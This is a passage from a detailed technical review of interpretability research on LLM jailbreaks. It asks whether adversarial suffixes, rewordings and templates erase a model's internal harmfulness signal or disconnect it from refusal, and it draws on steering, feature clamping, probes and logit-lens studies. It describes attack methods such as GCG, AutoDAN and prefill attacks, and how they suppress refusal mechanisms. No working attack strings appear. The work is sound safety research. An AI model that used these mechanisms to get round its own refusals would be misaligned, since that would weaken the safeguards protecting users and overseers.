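If a position encodes harmfulness, s should be positive for accepted harmful requests and negative for refused harmless ones. If it encodes refusal, the signs should be reversed.

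The signs followed harmfulness at the last message token in all three models, and they followed refusal at the final token. The refusal pattern at the final token appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the two tokens before the last message token and every template token up to the final one. Averaged over layers 9 to 20, both signs followed harmfulness in all three models only at the last message token.

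This last result is a little surprising, given the causal mask. At the last message token, the model can't detect that the message is over, because the end-of-message marker comes later. That token differs from the ones just before it only in its identity and in having the complete request behind it.

One half of the clustering evidence is weaker than the other. Zhao and colleagues gathered the accepted harmful requests separately for each position. For the last message token, they appear to have counted a request as accepted if the model answered it with the post-instruction tokens removed. That made examples easy to find in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, which also supplied the refused harmful requests used to compute the average. For the final token, they had to rely more on Sorry-Bench. The accepted harmful requests could therefore be close to the refused harmful average at the last message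 token and far from it at the final token partly because they came from different sources.

The refused harmless requests are better evidence because the same XSTest questions were on the harmless side at the last message token and on the refused side at the final token. The harmless average included other XSTest questions, which the models had answered, so a shared style may explain some of the closeness at the last message token, but it cannot explain why the same questions are on the refused side at the final token.

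Two further measurements support the distinction. On Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of held-out prompts had an average cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refused and −0.14 when it accepted. Zhao and colleagues also computed both directions separately for different kinds of risk. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other risks, compared with 0.89 for the equivalent refusal directions. This is roughly what one would expect, because kinds of harm differ more than refusals do.

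If the final token mostly encodes refusal, a direction read there should have stopped separating harmful from harmless instructions once the suffix made Vicuna comply, but it still separated them. The final token may carry some harmfulness information alongside the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues allow for this when they call their work an existence proof and suggest that the two concepts may be interleaved. Alternatively, the Vicuna direction may have tracked style rather than harmfulness.

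### Two scores for one prompt

To study jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues turned the comparison into two scores. The harmfulness score uses the last message token, and the refusal-cluster score uses the final token:

Δ_harmful = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)], at the last message token

Δ_refuse = average over layers of [cos(h, refused average) − cos(h, accepted average)], at the final token

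The scores called the model's "beliefs" about harmfulness and refusal each measure only which of two averages an activation is closer to.

The harmfulness and refusal measurements can disagree, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model has one layer and its vectors have two numbers each. Suppose also that the average vector for harmful messages at the last message token and the average for refused messages at the final token both point along (1, 0), while the averages for harmless and accepted messages at the corresponding tokens both point along (0, 1).

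| Invented prompt and token | Vector | Cosine with harmful or refused average | Cosine with harmless or accepted average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, last message token | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | +0.68 |
| Plain request, final token | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | +0.68 |
| Suffixed prompt, last message token | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Suffixed prompt, final token | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

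The suffixed prompt has a positive harmfulness score and a negative refusal-cluster score, as the disconnection account predicts. But its harmfulness score has fallen by more than two thirds, so someone who looked only at the signs would wrongly conclude that the suffix had not affected harmfulness.

Zhao and colleagues first plotted the two scores on Llama 2 for prompts without jailbreaks. The scores rose and fell together for ordinary prompts. Harmless requests that the model refused had clearly low harmfulness scores, and many harmful requests that it accepted had positive ones.

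They also changed the models' behavior without changing the prompts, by fine-tuning the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that they had not seen in training, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. A model can therefore accept a harmful request while its harmfulness signal is still readable. However, this result may not hold for suffixes, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and a suffix changes only its input.

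### The scores of suffixed prompts

Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of jailbreak (GCG suffixes, persuasive rewordings, and adversarial templates with the request inserted) with refused harmful requests. For suffixes and templates, the refusal-cluster score was generally negative, but the harmfulness score sometimes remained high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero.

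The qualification "in some cases" matters because the plot shows individual prompts and gives no count of how many suffixed ones kept a high score. On their project page, Zhao and colleagues also write that the harmfulness score stays large for "some jailbreak prompts", and they conclude that some methods may leave the judgment in place. In their NeurIPS slides, they omit the qualification and state that models "internally identify those jailbroken prompts as harmful, while deciding not to refuse them".

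The counts come from a different experiment. Zhao and colleagues took prompts that had jailbroken each model and classified them by the sign of the harmfulness score. Among those with adversarial suffixes, the score was positive for 100 percent on Llama 2, 91.0 percent on Llama 3 and 100 percent on Qwen2.

These figures are compatible with "in some cases", although they look stronger. The percentages count every score above zero, while "in some cases" refers to scores that remain high. A suffix could lower the score of most prompts and still leave nearly all of them positive, as in the invented example. The two results also rely on different averages. For the classification, Zhao and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The harmful group also included some requests that the models had accepted, because adding them improved accuracy.

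They do not report how many suffixed prompts they classified. If there were only 20 for a model, a perfect score would be compatible with a true rate as low as 86 percent (the lower limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval). With 200, the limit would be 98.5 percent.

### Which token the harmfulness score reads

Zhao and colleagues define their position as the last token of the user's instruction. They do not specify whether, with a suffix attached, this is the last token of the original request or of the suffix, and how much these percentages mean depends on which it is.

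If the harmfulness score is read at the last token of the request, it will be the same with and without the suffix, because the causal mask prevents that token from attending to the suffix after it. The 100 percent result on Llama 2 would then show only that the score works on those requests without the suffix.

If the harmfulness scores were measured at the last token of the suffix, the result was not guaranteed. A suffix that kept information about harm from spreading past the request would have produced scores near or below zero. Scores that stay positive at that token would mean that this information had passed through text optimized to defeat refusal.

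The second reading seems more likely. In their examples of jailbreak prompts, Zhao and colleagues treat the request and the suffix together as the user's message, and they apply one definition to all three kinds of attack. A persuasive rewording contains no separate original request, so for that attack the position can only be the end of the whole message. Using the same rule for suffixes would be the simplest choice. The 91.0 percent on Llama 3 is weak evidence for the same reading. Plain AdvBench requests resemble the ones behind the harmful average, so one would expect nearly all of them to score positive, and the nine-point shortfall suggests that the suffix affected some of the scores. But Zhao and colleagues do not give the figure for the same requests without suffixes.

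None of this is proof, and neither Zhao and colleagues' project page nor the discussion under their summary on the forum LessWrong settles the question. Their code is public, so anyone could settle it by computing the harmfulness score for each request with and without its suffix. If the two scores are identical every time, the reading comes from the request.

Even if harmfulness could be read from the suffix, it might still be lost before the final token. The template tokens come after the suffix, and the blocking experiments described earlier show that the suffix has most of its effect on those tokens. The refusal-cluster score does not test for this loss, because it measures closeness to refused and accepted prompts.

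*From Stories to Features* (2026) used Faster-GCG, a variant of the original search, to find suffixes for requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The researchers compared activations with and without the suffix at the last special token before the reply, using a dictionary of directions that each stand for a named concept. The safety-related concepts that shifted most moved toward their opposites. On Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was in a concept for fulfilling requests written in cipher, so the suffix may work partly by making the model treat the gibberish as a coded request. Because the researchers selected the concepts that shifted most, their results give little evidence about whether a harmfulness signal remained among those that shifted less.

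### The zero threshold and the average over layers

The sign of the harmfulness score depends on where one draws the line. Zhao and colleagues use zero, which assigns a prompt to whichever average it is closer to, and they acknowledge that the right value may be different because the two groups overlap. It helps to write the score at one layer in another form, with m₁ and m₂ for the harmful and harmless averages, each scaled to length one:

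s = h · (m₁ − m₂) / |h|

The score's sign depends only on the component of h along m₁ − m₂. A suffix that adds something at right angles to that difference shrinks the score toward zero without changing its sign. The sign can change if the suffix adds something along the difference, even something unrelated to harm. Suffix tokens are gibberish, and neither average contains anything like them, so their contribution along the difference could be positive or negative.

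Zhao and colleagues applied the score to ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to a chatbot, which gives some evidence of how it behaves on unfamiliar text. On Llama 2, the score was positive for 64.7 percent of safe messages. A positive score on a suffixed prompt is therefore weak evidence that Llama 2 judges the prompt harmful, since unfamiliar text tends to score positive anyway. On Qwen2, the score was positive for only 19.9 percent of safe messages and 34.0 percent of unsafe ones. Because the score leans toward harmless on unfamiliar text in Qwen2, the 100 percent positive rate on suffixed prompts is stronger evidence, provided that the reading came from the suffix.

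The control described earlier, harmless requests with the same suffixes attached, would settle the question. Zhao and colleagues do not report scores for such prompts, so even the Qwen2 figure could be an effect of the gibberish in the suffixes.

The harmfulness score weights all layers equally, so it can also hide a change that occurs in only some of them. Imagine a model with 32 layers in which a suffixed prompt scores +0.05 in the first 20 and −0.05 in the last 12. Its mean score is +0.0125, so the prompt counts as harmful, although in the last 12 layers it lies closer to the harmless average. Zhao and colleagues treat the middle layers as more important for harmfulness and average over only those when they compare token positions. Plotting the score at each layer for suffixed prompts, as they do for plain prompts, would show whether harmfulness fades partway through the model.

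All three models are also small and, by the standards of 2026, old. Zhao and colleagues chose them because they had limited computing resources, and they warn that their findings may not hold for larger models. One reason to take this warning seriously is that the harmfulness directions for different risks were further apart in Qwen2 and Llama 3 than in the older Llama 2. If that trend continues, a single average for all harmful prompts will describe newer models less well. A suffixed prompt could then score below zero because its kind of harm is far from the average, even though the harmfulness information is still intact.

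## Interventions that separate harmfulness from refusal

Even if a harmfulness signal survives a suffix, it may have no effect on the reply. A probe can read any direction in a model's activations, but later layers respond only to the directions that their weights pick out. Suppose a later component takes as its input the dot product of the activation h with a vector w. Adding a multiple of a direction v changes that input by

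w · (h + αv) − w · h = α(w · v)

The change is zero if v is at right angles to w. If v were at right angles to everything that later layers read, a probe could still recover the value along v perfectly, but changing that value would not change the model's reply.

If steering the activation along v changes the model's reply, a later computation depends on v. Harmfulness and refusal are still hard to tell apart this way, because adding either direction may make the model refuse.

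### Steering toward refusal

Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests that their models normally answer and added either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the requests' tokens, one layer at a time. Llama 3 refused up to 94 percent of the requests when they added the harmfulness direction, at layer 9, and 100 percent when they added the refusal direction at layer 11. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. The researchers speculate that models derive refusal from harmfulness, but that the harmfulness signal is sometimes not enough by itself to cause refusal.

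The harmfulness and refusal directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama 2. About a tenth of the harmfulness vector's length therefore lies along the refusal direction, so harmfulness steering probably does more than add the refusal direction. Later layers may convert the harmfulness signal into a refusal signal. The evidence is limited because the 94 percent figure comes from Llama 3 and the cosine from Llama 2, where harmfulness steering was much less effective. Zhao and colleagues also describe no control with a random vector of the same length, so some of the refusals may come from a general disruption of the model.

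### A question that harmful requests should answer with agreement

To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues combined steering with the harm question introduced earlier, where "Certainly" means harmful and "No" means harmless. They call this the reply inversion task. Steering along a direction that represents harm should push the answer toward "Certainly", while steering along one that represents refusal should push it toward "No".

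The table compares these predictions with the answers Qwen2 tended to give. A plus sign means the researchers added the direction, and a minus sign means they subtracted it.

| Request | Steering | Prediction if the direction represents harm | Prediction if it represents refusal | Qwen2's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | + harmfulness | Certainly | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | + refusal | Certainly | No | No |
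| Harmless | − refusal | No | Certainly | Certainly |
| Harmful | − harmfulness | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | − refusal | No | Certainly | Certainly |

The harmfulness direction behaved like a representation of harm in both of its rows, and the refusal direction behaved like a push toward refusal in all three of its rows. However, the rows are not equally strong evidence. When Zhao and colleagues added the refusal direction to a harmless request, or subtracted it from a harmful one, the model's answer did not change, which would also have happened if the direction had no effect.

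The row for subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request is more informative, because Qwen2 then tended to say that the request could cause harm. If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made the request look even safer. The direction evidently affects whether the model is more likely to produce a word of agreement or refusal, even when that makes its stated judgment wrong.

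In every wording that Zhao and colleagues list, answering "Certainly" means the prompt is harmful. GCG suffixes also lower the component along the refusal direction, which is another reason to swap the two answer words when asking a model about a suffixed prompt.

### Which tokens the researchers steered

Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, so as to change only the model's interpretation of the request. They added the refusal direction to every input token, including the question and the post-instruction tokens, because adding it only to the request had almost no effect on Qwen2.

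The table's rows therefore differ in both which vector was added and where it was added. A vector added at the final token can act almost directly on the choice of the first word, while one added at a request token can affect the answer only through attention. Any vector added at the later position might therefore change the wording, and any vector added at the earlier position might change the content.

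At the same request tokens, the harmfulness direction flipped answers while the refusal direction barely changed them, which partly answers this suspicion. Zhao and colleagues also took difference-in-means directions from several token positions and added each one before the question. On both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last message token flipped the most answers. The opposite comparison, with the harmfulness direction added at the question and template tokens, is missing.

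Zhao and colleagues changed the vectors at the request's own tokens. A suffix can't change those vectors, because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. Their result is good evidence that a model uses harmfulness information at the request's tokens when someone asks it about harm, but it doesn't establish that harmfulness information at a suffix or template token affects whether the model refuses.

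The researchers also varied the wording of the question. On Qwen2, two other versions, one about wrongdoing and one about ethical standards, gave similar results. For Llama 3, they used a version that asks whether complying with the request would be harmful. They adapted the question to each model because the models sometimes answered the original request instead, a problem the researchers expect to disappear in larger models. Adapting the question is reasonable because those answers give no information, but it leaves some room to choose the wording that separates the directions most cleanly.

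A single harmfulness direction is a simplification. Zhao and colleagues computed harmfulness directions from different kinds of risk and subtracted each from Qwen2's representations of harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence. At the best layer for each direction, the one from the same category changed all the answers to "No", as did the one for adult content. The direction for political campaigning changed only 32 percent of them, and the direction averaged over all categories changed 52 percent. An experiment that restores or removes the average direction in suffixed prompts could therefore miss much of what the model represents about a particular kind of harm.

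### How much refusal depends on the template tokens

The refusal direction affected answers to the harm question only when it was applied to tokens after the request. As described earlier, refusals dropped when Zhao and colleagues deleted the post-instruction tokens, which also suggests that part of the refusal forms at those tokens.

Deletion is a crude intervention because it leaves the model with a prompt unlike those in its safety training. Zhao and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counted any other output as acceptance. In one of their examples, Llama 2 was asked for a tutorial on manipulating people and began an article about magicians and their tricks, which reads more like a continuation of the prompt than an answer to it.

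Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, saw a similar drop in refusals on two other models, but attributed it to the unfamiliar format and not necessarily to a missing refusal signal. They then measured internal features tied to refusal. These features were most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt, and their activation dropped sharply when the prompt lacked those tokens. This supports locating the refusal signal at those tokens, independently of how a model behaves with a broken template.

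Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, left the template in place and changed what it held. They propose that safety training takes a shortcut: models come to rely too heavily on information gathered at the template tokens when they judge whether a request is harmful. They call this template-anchored safety alignment, and they tested it on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama and Mistral families. Each harmful request had a harmless partner with the same number of tokens, so that the researchers could copy an internal state r from one run into the other. They measured the effect on a score m for the model's tendency to comply:

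indirect effect = m(harmful request, with r from the harmless request) − m(harmful request)

Copying states at the template tokens raised compliance much more than copying them at the request's tokens. In a separate test, changing only the template states while the model wrote its reply made it comply with unmodified harmful requests.

A suffix cannot alter the request's tokens, but this evidence suggests that the intact information there gives limited protection. If the template tokens have already collected misleading information, the model largely acts on that. The result doesn't show which kind of information the template tokens collect, because copying states from a harmless request removed both the signs of harm and any preparation to refuse.

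### Splitting harm features from refusal features

Yeo and colleagues tried to find out which signal drives the other. They studied the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature, each a is the strength of that feature on a given token, and most strengths are zero. Researchers often interpret a feature by looking at the text where it is strongest.

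The researchers searched for relevant features in two stages. They first computed a refusal direction and kept the ten features at each layer whose directions were closest to it. They then estimated how much each of these features contributed to "I" as the first word of the reply, since refusals often begin with "I cannot". They compared each feature's strength in the ordinary run with its strength after ablating the refusal direction, and used gradients to approximate the effect of swapping one for the other. They kept the 20 features with the largest estimated effects. The first stage was necessary because searching only by effect on that word tended to return irrelevant features, such as ones for creativity or programming syntax.

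Yeo and colleagues split these features into two groups by running the search separately on seven categories of harmful request, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. Seven features appeared in all seven sets on Gemma, and ten did on Llama. They call these refusal features, reasoning that the categories have refusal in common. They treat the rest of each category's set as harm features.

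This definition would put a general feature for "harmful", active across all seven categories, in the refusal group, although Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction should capture that kind of concept. Both groups also come from a pool of features selected for their closeness to the refusal direction, with average cosines of 0.23 for the refusal features and 0.19 for the harm features, so representations of harm orthogonal to refusal were unlikely to enter the pool. The two teams agree that harm and refusal are distinct, but they separate them in different ways.

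Yeo and colleagues next multiplied the harm features' strengths by −3, which they call clamping, and let the rest of the model respond. They measured the effect on the refusal features at the template tokens as a suppression rate:

suppression = (activation before − activation after) / activation before

As a control, they clamped a random set of features a hundred times larger.

| Model | Features clamped | Suppression of refusal features | Drop in the probability of "I" |
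|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Clamping the harm features about halved the activity of the refusal features in both Llama and Gemma. This is some of the best evidence that harm information feeds into refusal, since the researchers changed one group of features and measured the other. In another experiment, they froze the refusal features at their original values, clamped the harm features, and checked how often the model gave a harmful answer. Llama rarely did, as one would expect if harm features act mainly through refusal features. Gemma did so more often, so its harm features may also affect refusal by another route.

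The size of the effect calls for some caution. Multiplying a feature by −3 does much more than remove it. A strength of 2 becomes −6, whereas an attack that erased the feature would bring it only to 0. The random features are also a weak control because nobody selected them for closeness to the refusal direction, and some of the suppression may come just from pushing the activation against that direction. A fairer control would use features that are as close to the refusal direction as the tested ones but unrelated to harm.

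### Suffixes made of readable words

Yeo and colleagues then used the two groups to study attacks. They had hoped to include GCG suffixes but found them ineffective on both models, so they used a collection called AdvSuffixes, whose suffixes contain framing words such as "fictional" or "satirical". Like GCG suffixes, these leave the request unchanged, but they have a meaning that typical GCG strings lack. When "fictional" follows a dangerous request, a model may reasonably interpret the request differently, so a weaker harm signal would not necessarily be a malfunction.

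For each prompt, the researchers added the suffix one token at a time and tracked the refusal features. In one Gemma example, suppression of these features rose sharply when the word "fictional" was added. The researchers also clamped the harm features at each step and found that clamping added much less suppression after that word than before it. They conclude that certain suffix tokens affect the refusal features much as clamping the harm features does.

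The smaller effect of clamping could mean that the suffix cuts the link from harm to refusal, but it could also mean that the suffix has already reduced the refusal features, leaving less to suppress. The first two columns of the table below give the average suppression from clamping the harm features alone and from adding the full suffix alone. The last column is a simple calculation of how much suppression clamping would add after the suffix if it still removed the same fraction of the remaining activity.

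| Model | Clamping alone | Suffix alone | Calculated extra suppression from clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

On Gemma, the suffix leaves 0.28 of the original activity, and half of that is 0.14. The contribution of clamping would therefore shrink by more than two thirds even if the link were fully intact. Erasure would also make the contribution smaller, because clamping has little effect on harm features that the suffix has already silenced. Telling these cases apart would require measuring the harm features themselves at the tokens after the suffix.

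Yeo and colleagues did measure both groups of features for a different attack, which rewords harmful requests to look innocent. They had GPT-4o turn these disguised prompts back into plainly harmful ones and kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain version. The figures are the average fraction by which the features were weaker in the disguised version than in the plain one.

| Model | Outcome for the disguised prompt | Loss in refusal features | Loss in harm features |
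|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful answer | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No harmful answer | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answer | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No harmful answer | 0.10 | 0.05 |

On Llama, successful disguises weakened the refusal features far more than the harm features, roughly as expected if the harm judgment is disconnected from refusal. On Gemma, both groups of features became much less active. Sparse autoencoder features often respond to particular words, though, and these prompts replace the harmful words. A GCG suffix leaves those words in place, so the Gemma result gives little reason to expect that GCG would also weaken the harm features.

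The gibberish in a GCG suffix may also work through different concepts than a word like "fictional" does. One possible example is the cipher-related shift that *From Stories to Features* reported on Qwen3-8B, although nobody has tested whether that shift causes compliance.

A last experiment by Yeo and colleagues leaves open whether the model still represents disguised requests as harmful. They trained probes on plain harmful and harmless requests and applied them to disguised prompts that had succeeded. On Llama, a probe on the full activations labeled 97 percent of these prompts harmful. They reported this as 3 percent accuracy because they wanted to track refusal and so counted "harmless" as the correct label. But a probe on random features labeled 99 percent harmful, so the 97 percent figure could come from a probe that labels nearly everything harmful.

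### Restoring a signal while the attack is in place

The steering and reply inversion experiments both used ordinary prompts, and an adversarial suffix might change how the model responds to the directions. A more direct test would restore only the harmfulness signal in a suffixed prompt and check whether the model refuses again. No study considered so far has done this with an optimized suffix, but several have run similar experiments.

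Leong and colleagues intervened during the reply, using a direction learned at the template tokens to detect harmfulness. They measured it at each token of the reply and added more of it wherever the reading exceeded a threshold. Against AmpleGCG, a method that generates GCG-like suffixes, this cut the attack success rate from 62.3 to 5.7 percent on Gemma-2-9B and from 29.6 to 3.1 percent on Llama-3-8B. Since the correction applies only above the threshold, some signal must have been readable in many of these replies despite the suffix. However, the direction is a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, much like a refusal direction. So, as with Yu and colleagues' reset, the result can't show whether the suffix erases the harmfulness judgment or disconnects it from refusal.

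Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, restored refusals without adding a vector. They paused a reply partway through, inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and let the model write up to 20 more tokens to see whether it would refuse. On Gemma-2-9B, this raised the refusal rate on AdvBench requests from 0.4 to 90.8 percent when the first 500 tokens of a harmful reply were already written. Against GCG and three other attacks on the prompt, the method also did better than a defense that fine-tunes the model to refuse midway through a reply.

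These refusals do not show that the model had judged the suffixed prompt harmful all along, because it may have recognized only that its own answer was harmful. The inserted tokens can attend to the harmful text that the model has just written. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and benign conversations were hard to separate at the template tokens right after the prompt and became easier to separate as the reply grew. The same difficulty applies to a baseline in which they ask the model whether its previous response was harmful, since a model could answer correctly even if it had misjudged the request.

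*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* came closest to the missing experiment, but it used a prefill attack instead of a suffix. On 100 harmful requests, adding a harm direction to the tokens of the reply restored refusal in 48 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval, 38 to 58 percent). Random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the harm direction, restored refusal in 14 percent of cases on average. The 34-point difference suggests that the direction itself matters. But results for the 24 random vectors ranged from 0 to 60 percent, so at least one restored refusal more often than the harm direction did. A similar experiment on suffixes would need many random vectors, because comparison with only one could make the harm direction look either useless or highly specific.

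The three accounts predict different results if a researcher keeps the suffix in place but resets either the harmfulness or the refusal component, at the tokens after the suffix, to its level on the plain request.

| Account | Harmfulness restored | Refusal restored |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Refusals return | Refusals return |
| Disconnection | Little change | Refusals return |
| Outweighing | Little change | Little change |

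Yu and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, corresponds roughly to the last column, and refusals did return. The result in the harmfulness column would therefore be the one that distinguishes erasure from disconnection. A null result there would mean little unless the harmfulness component at those tokens normally affects refusal, so the researcher should first remove it from plain harmful requests and check that refusals fall.

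Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, then compared activations at the final prompt token, from which the reply begins. They computed the difference in means between harmful requests that the models now accepted and harmless ones. Adding this difference to harmless requests still caused high refusal rates, although the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. So the final token still carried some information about the distinction that could drive refusal, even though the models answered both kinds of request. One could run a similar test on GCG by computing the difference between harmful and harmless requests that carry the same suffix, then adding it to plain harmless requests. If the model then refused, this would show that the final token still carried usable information about harmfulness despite the suffix.

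## Probes and the logit lens at the final token, layer by layer

Two teams read the final token's activations at every layer to see what information remains under a jailbreak, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the model's early layers still classify a jailbreak as unethical, but its later layers fail to turn that classification into a refusal. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues studied five of the same models and concluded that jailbreaks make the model encode harmful requests as safe. The teams' measurements of GCG suffixes fit neither conclusion well and look more like outweighing.

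### How the logit lens works

Every layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the scores (logits) that a model gives to possible next words can be written in terms of the activation h(l) after any layer l:

logits = Norm(h(l) + updates from all later layers) · W

Norm is the model's final normalization step, and W is the output matrix, which has one column for each word. The logit lens leaves out the later updates:

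lens(l) = Norm(h(l)) · W

This gives the words the model would predict if it stopped at layer l. Comparing two words amounts to reading the activation along a direction, as a linear probe does (leaving normalization aside):

score("Sure") − score("Sorry") = h(l) · (column for "Sure" − column for "Sorry")

A probe learns its direction from labeled prompts, whereas the logit lens uses directions from the model's output matrix. The lens can therefore show which word the model is about to produce, but it misses any information about harm that does not favor a particular word.

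The lens probability of refusal words can also drop while the refusal signal stays at full strength, because that probability depends on the scores of other words too. Suppose "Sorry" scores 9 and "Sure" scores 5 on a plain harmful request, and a suffix raises "Sure" to 12. If these were the only two words, the probability of "Sorry" would fall from 98 to 5 percent, although its score stayed at 9.

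The logit lens is reliable only if middle layers encode upcoming words in the same way as the last layer, and often they don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the lens works poorly on several model families. On BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top word in more than half of the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's predictions in most layers were biased toward some words by 4 to 5 bits, compared with the model's final output. A "Sorry" in the middle layers therefore means little unless the lens gives a different result for other prompts at the same layer of the same model.

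Belrose and colleagues correct for this with a tuned lens, which learns a separate map for each layer to bring that layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. A tuned lens trained on the original LLaMA worked nearly as well on Vicuna-13B as one trained on Vicuna itself. The two jailbreak studies used the plain logit lens.

### Telling jailbreaks apart from other prompts

Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the final token's activations at each layer. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two similar benchmarks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. Accuracy passed 95 percent within the first few layers, even on base models. Base models have had no safety training, so the classifiers there were probably not detecting preparation to refuse. The classifiers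 may partly have been detecting style, because the two sets of prompts came from different sources.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the logit lens showed a later stage, from about layer 16 to layer 24, in which harmless prompts decoded to words with a positive tone and harmful prompts to words with a negative tone. The last layers then turned these into the usual opening words of an answer or a refusal. Base models lacked this stage. Zhou and colleagues infer that models learn to recognize harm in early training, and that safety training links this recognition to a negative reaction.

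Zhou and colleagues added a third class to the classifiers to find out which stage jailbreaks disrupt. It contained prompts from GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fictional scenes. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the linear classifier separated the three classes with 98.0 percent accuracy at layer 2 and 99.3 percent at layer 5. They take this as evidence that jailbreaks do not disrupt the model's early judgment.

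A classifier with a separate label for jailbreaks can score perfectly by recognizing gibberish or nested fiction, without using any information about harm. High accuracy therefore shows that jailbreak prompts differ from both harmful and harmless prompts, but not which of the two they resemble more.

In the middle layers, the jailbreak prompts decoded to a mixture of words on Mistral-7B and to openings such as "Sure" and "Step" on Vicuna-7B. Zhou and colleagues tried to reproduce this effect without a jailbreak. They gave the model a plain harmful request and, while it chose its first word, replaced the final token's activation at layer 23 with one recorded from a harmless prompt. Harmful answers rose from 11 to 79 percent on Vicuna-7B and from 0.2 to 24 percent on Llama-3-8B, but only from 0 to 1.7 percent on Llama-2-7B. The replacement removes both any harmfulness information and any refusal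 signal at that token, so the experiment cannot show which one a jailbreak disrupts.

### "Safe" readings and the accuracy of the probes

He et al. gave their probes only two labels, harmful and safe, so every jailbreak prompt had to be classified as one or the other. To control for style, they had GPT-4 rewrite each of 200 AdvBench requests as a harmless one with similar wording. For example, a request about stealing personal information became one about protecting it.

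They trained three kinds of probe on 70 percent of these pairs: a linear classifier, a cluster probe that measured whether an activation was closer to the harmful or the safe average, and a PCA probe that projected the activation onto the direction along which the prompts varied most. On Llama-2-7B, all three approached 99 percent accuracy on the remaining pairs from about layer 10.

The researchers then applied the probes to seven attacks on Llama-2-7B and 13B, Llama-3-8B, and Vicuna-7B and 13B. Besides GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and DeepInception, they tested ReNeLLM, which hides the request in a task such as completing a table; CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and supplies code to decode it; and GPTFuzz, which generates role-play templates automatically. An earlier version of the study, *JailbreakLens*, by He, Xu and colleagues, dates from November 2024, which helps explain why the models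 are old.

The probes gave most attacks a high probability of being safe in roughly the first ten layers. He et al. infer that jailbreaks work mainly by making the model perceive harmful requests as safe. But on Llama-2-7B the probes reach their full accuracy only at about layer 10, so these readings come from the layers where the probes are least reliable. If a probe at layer 5 also labels some plain harmful requests safe, its "safe" label for a jailbreak is not evidence that the jailbreak deceived the model. A fair comparison would report how often the probes mislabel plain harmful requests at each early layer.

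The final token may also have received little of the relevant information by then. According to *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026), refusal depends mostly on the instruction's tokens in early layers and more on the post-instruction tokens in middle layers. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers did well at the final token in much earlier layers, but those classifiers could use differences in style that He and colleagues had largely removed.

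In the later layers, where the probes are accurate, their results differ by attack. On Llama-2-7B, the probes labeled DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon prompts safe in every layer, but AutoDAN and PAIR prompts harmful in the final layers. He and colleagues plot a curve for GCG but give no values and don't name it in either group. They conclude that, apart from rule-based and demonstration-based attacks, the model gradually identifies jailbreaks as harmful in deeper layers. This should include GCG, which is a gradient-based attack. If so, the probes moved toward "harmful" on suffixed prompts just as they became reliable, which is hard to reconcile with the suffix erasing the model's harmfulness judgment.

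### "Sure" and "Sorry" under a GCG suffix

He and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Llama-2-7B from layer 16 upward. Harmless prompts decoded to words such as "Sure" from about layer 18, with no refusal words at any layer shown, while harmful prompts decoded to refusal words throughout. Their example of a GCG prompt matched neither pattern, as "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among its five most likely words, with "Sure" far ahead in the last few layers.

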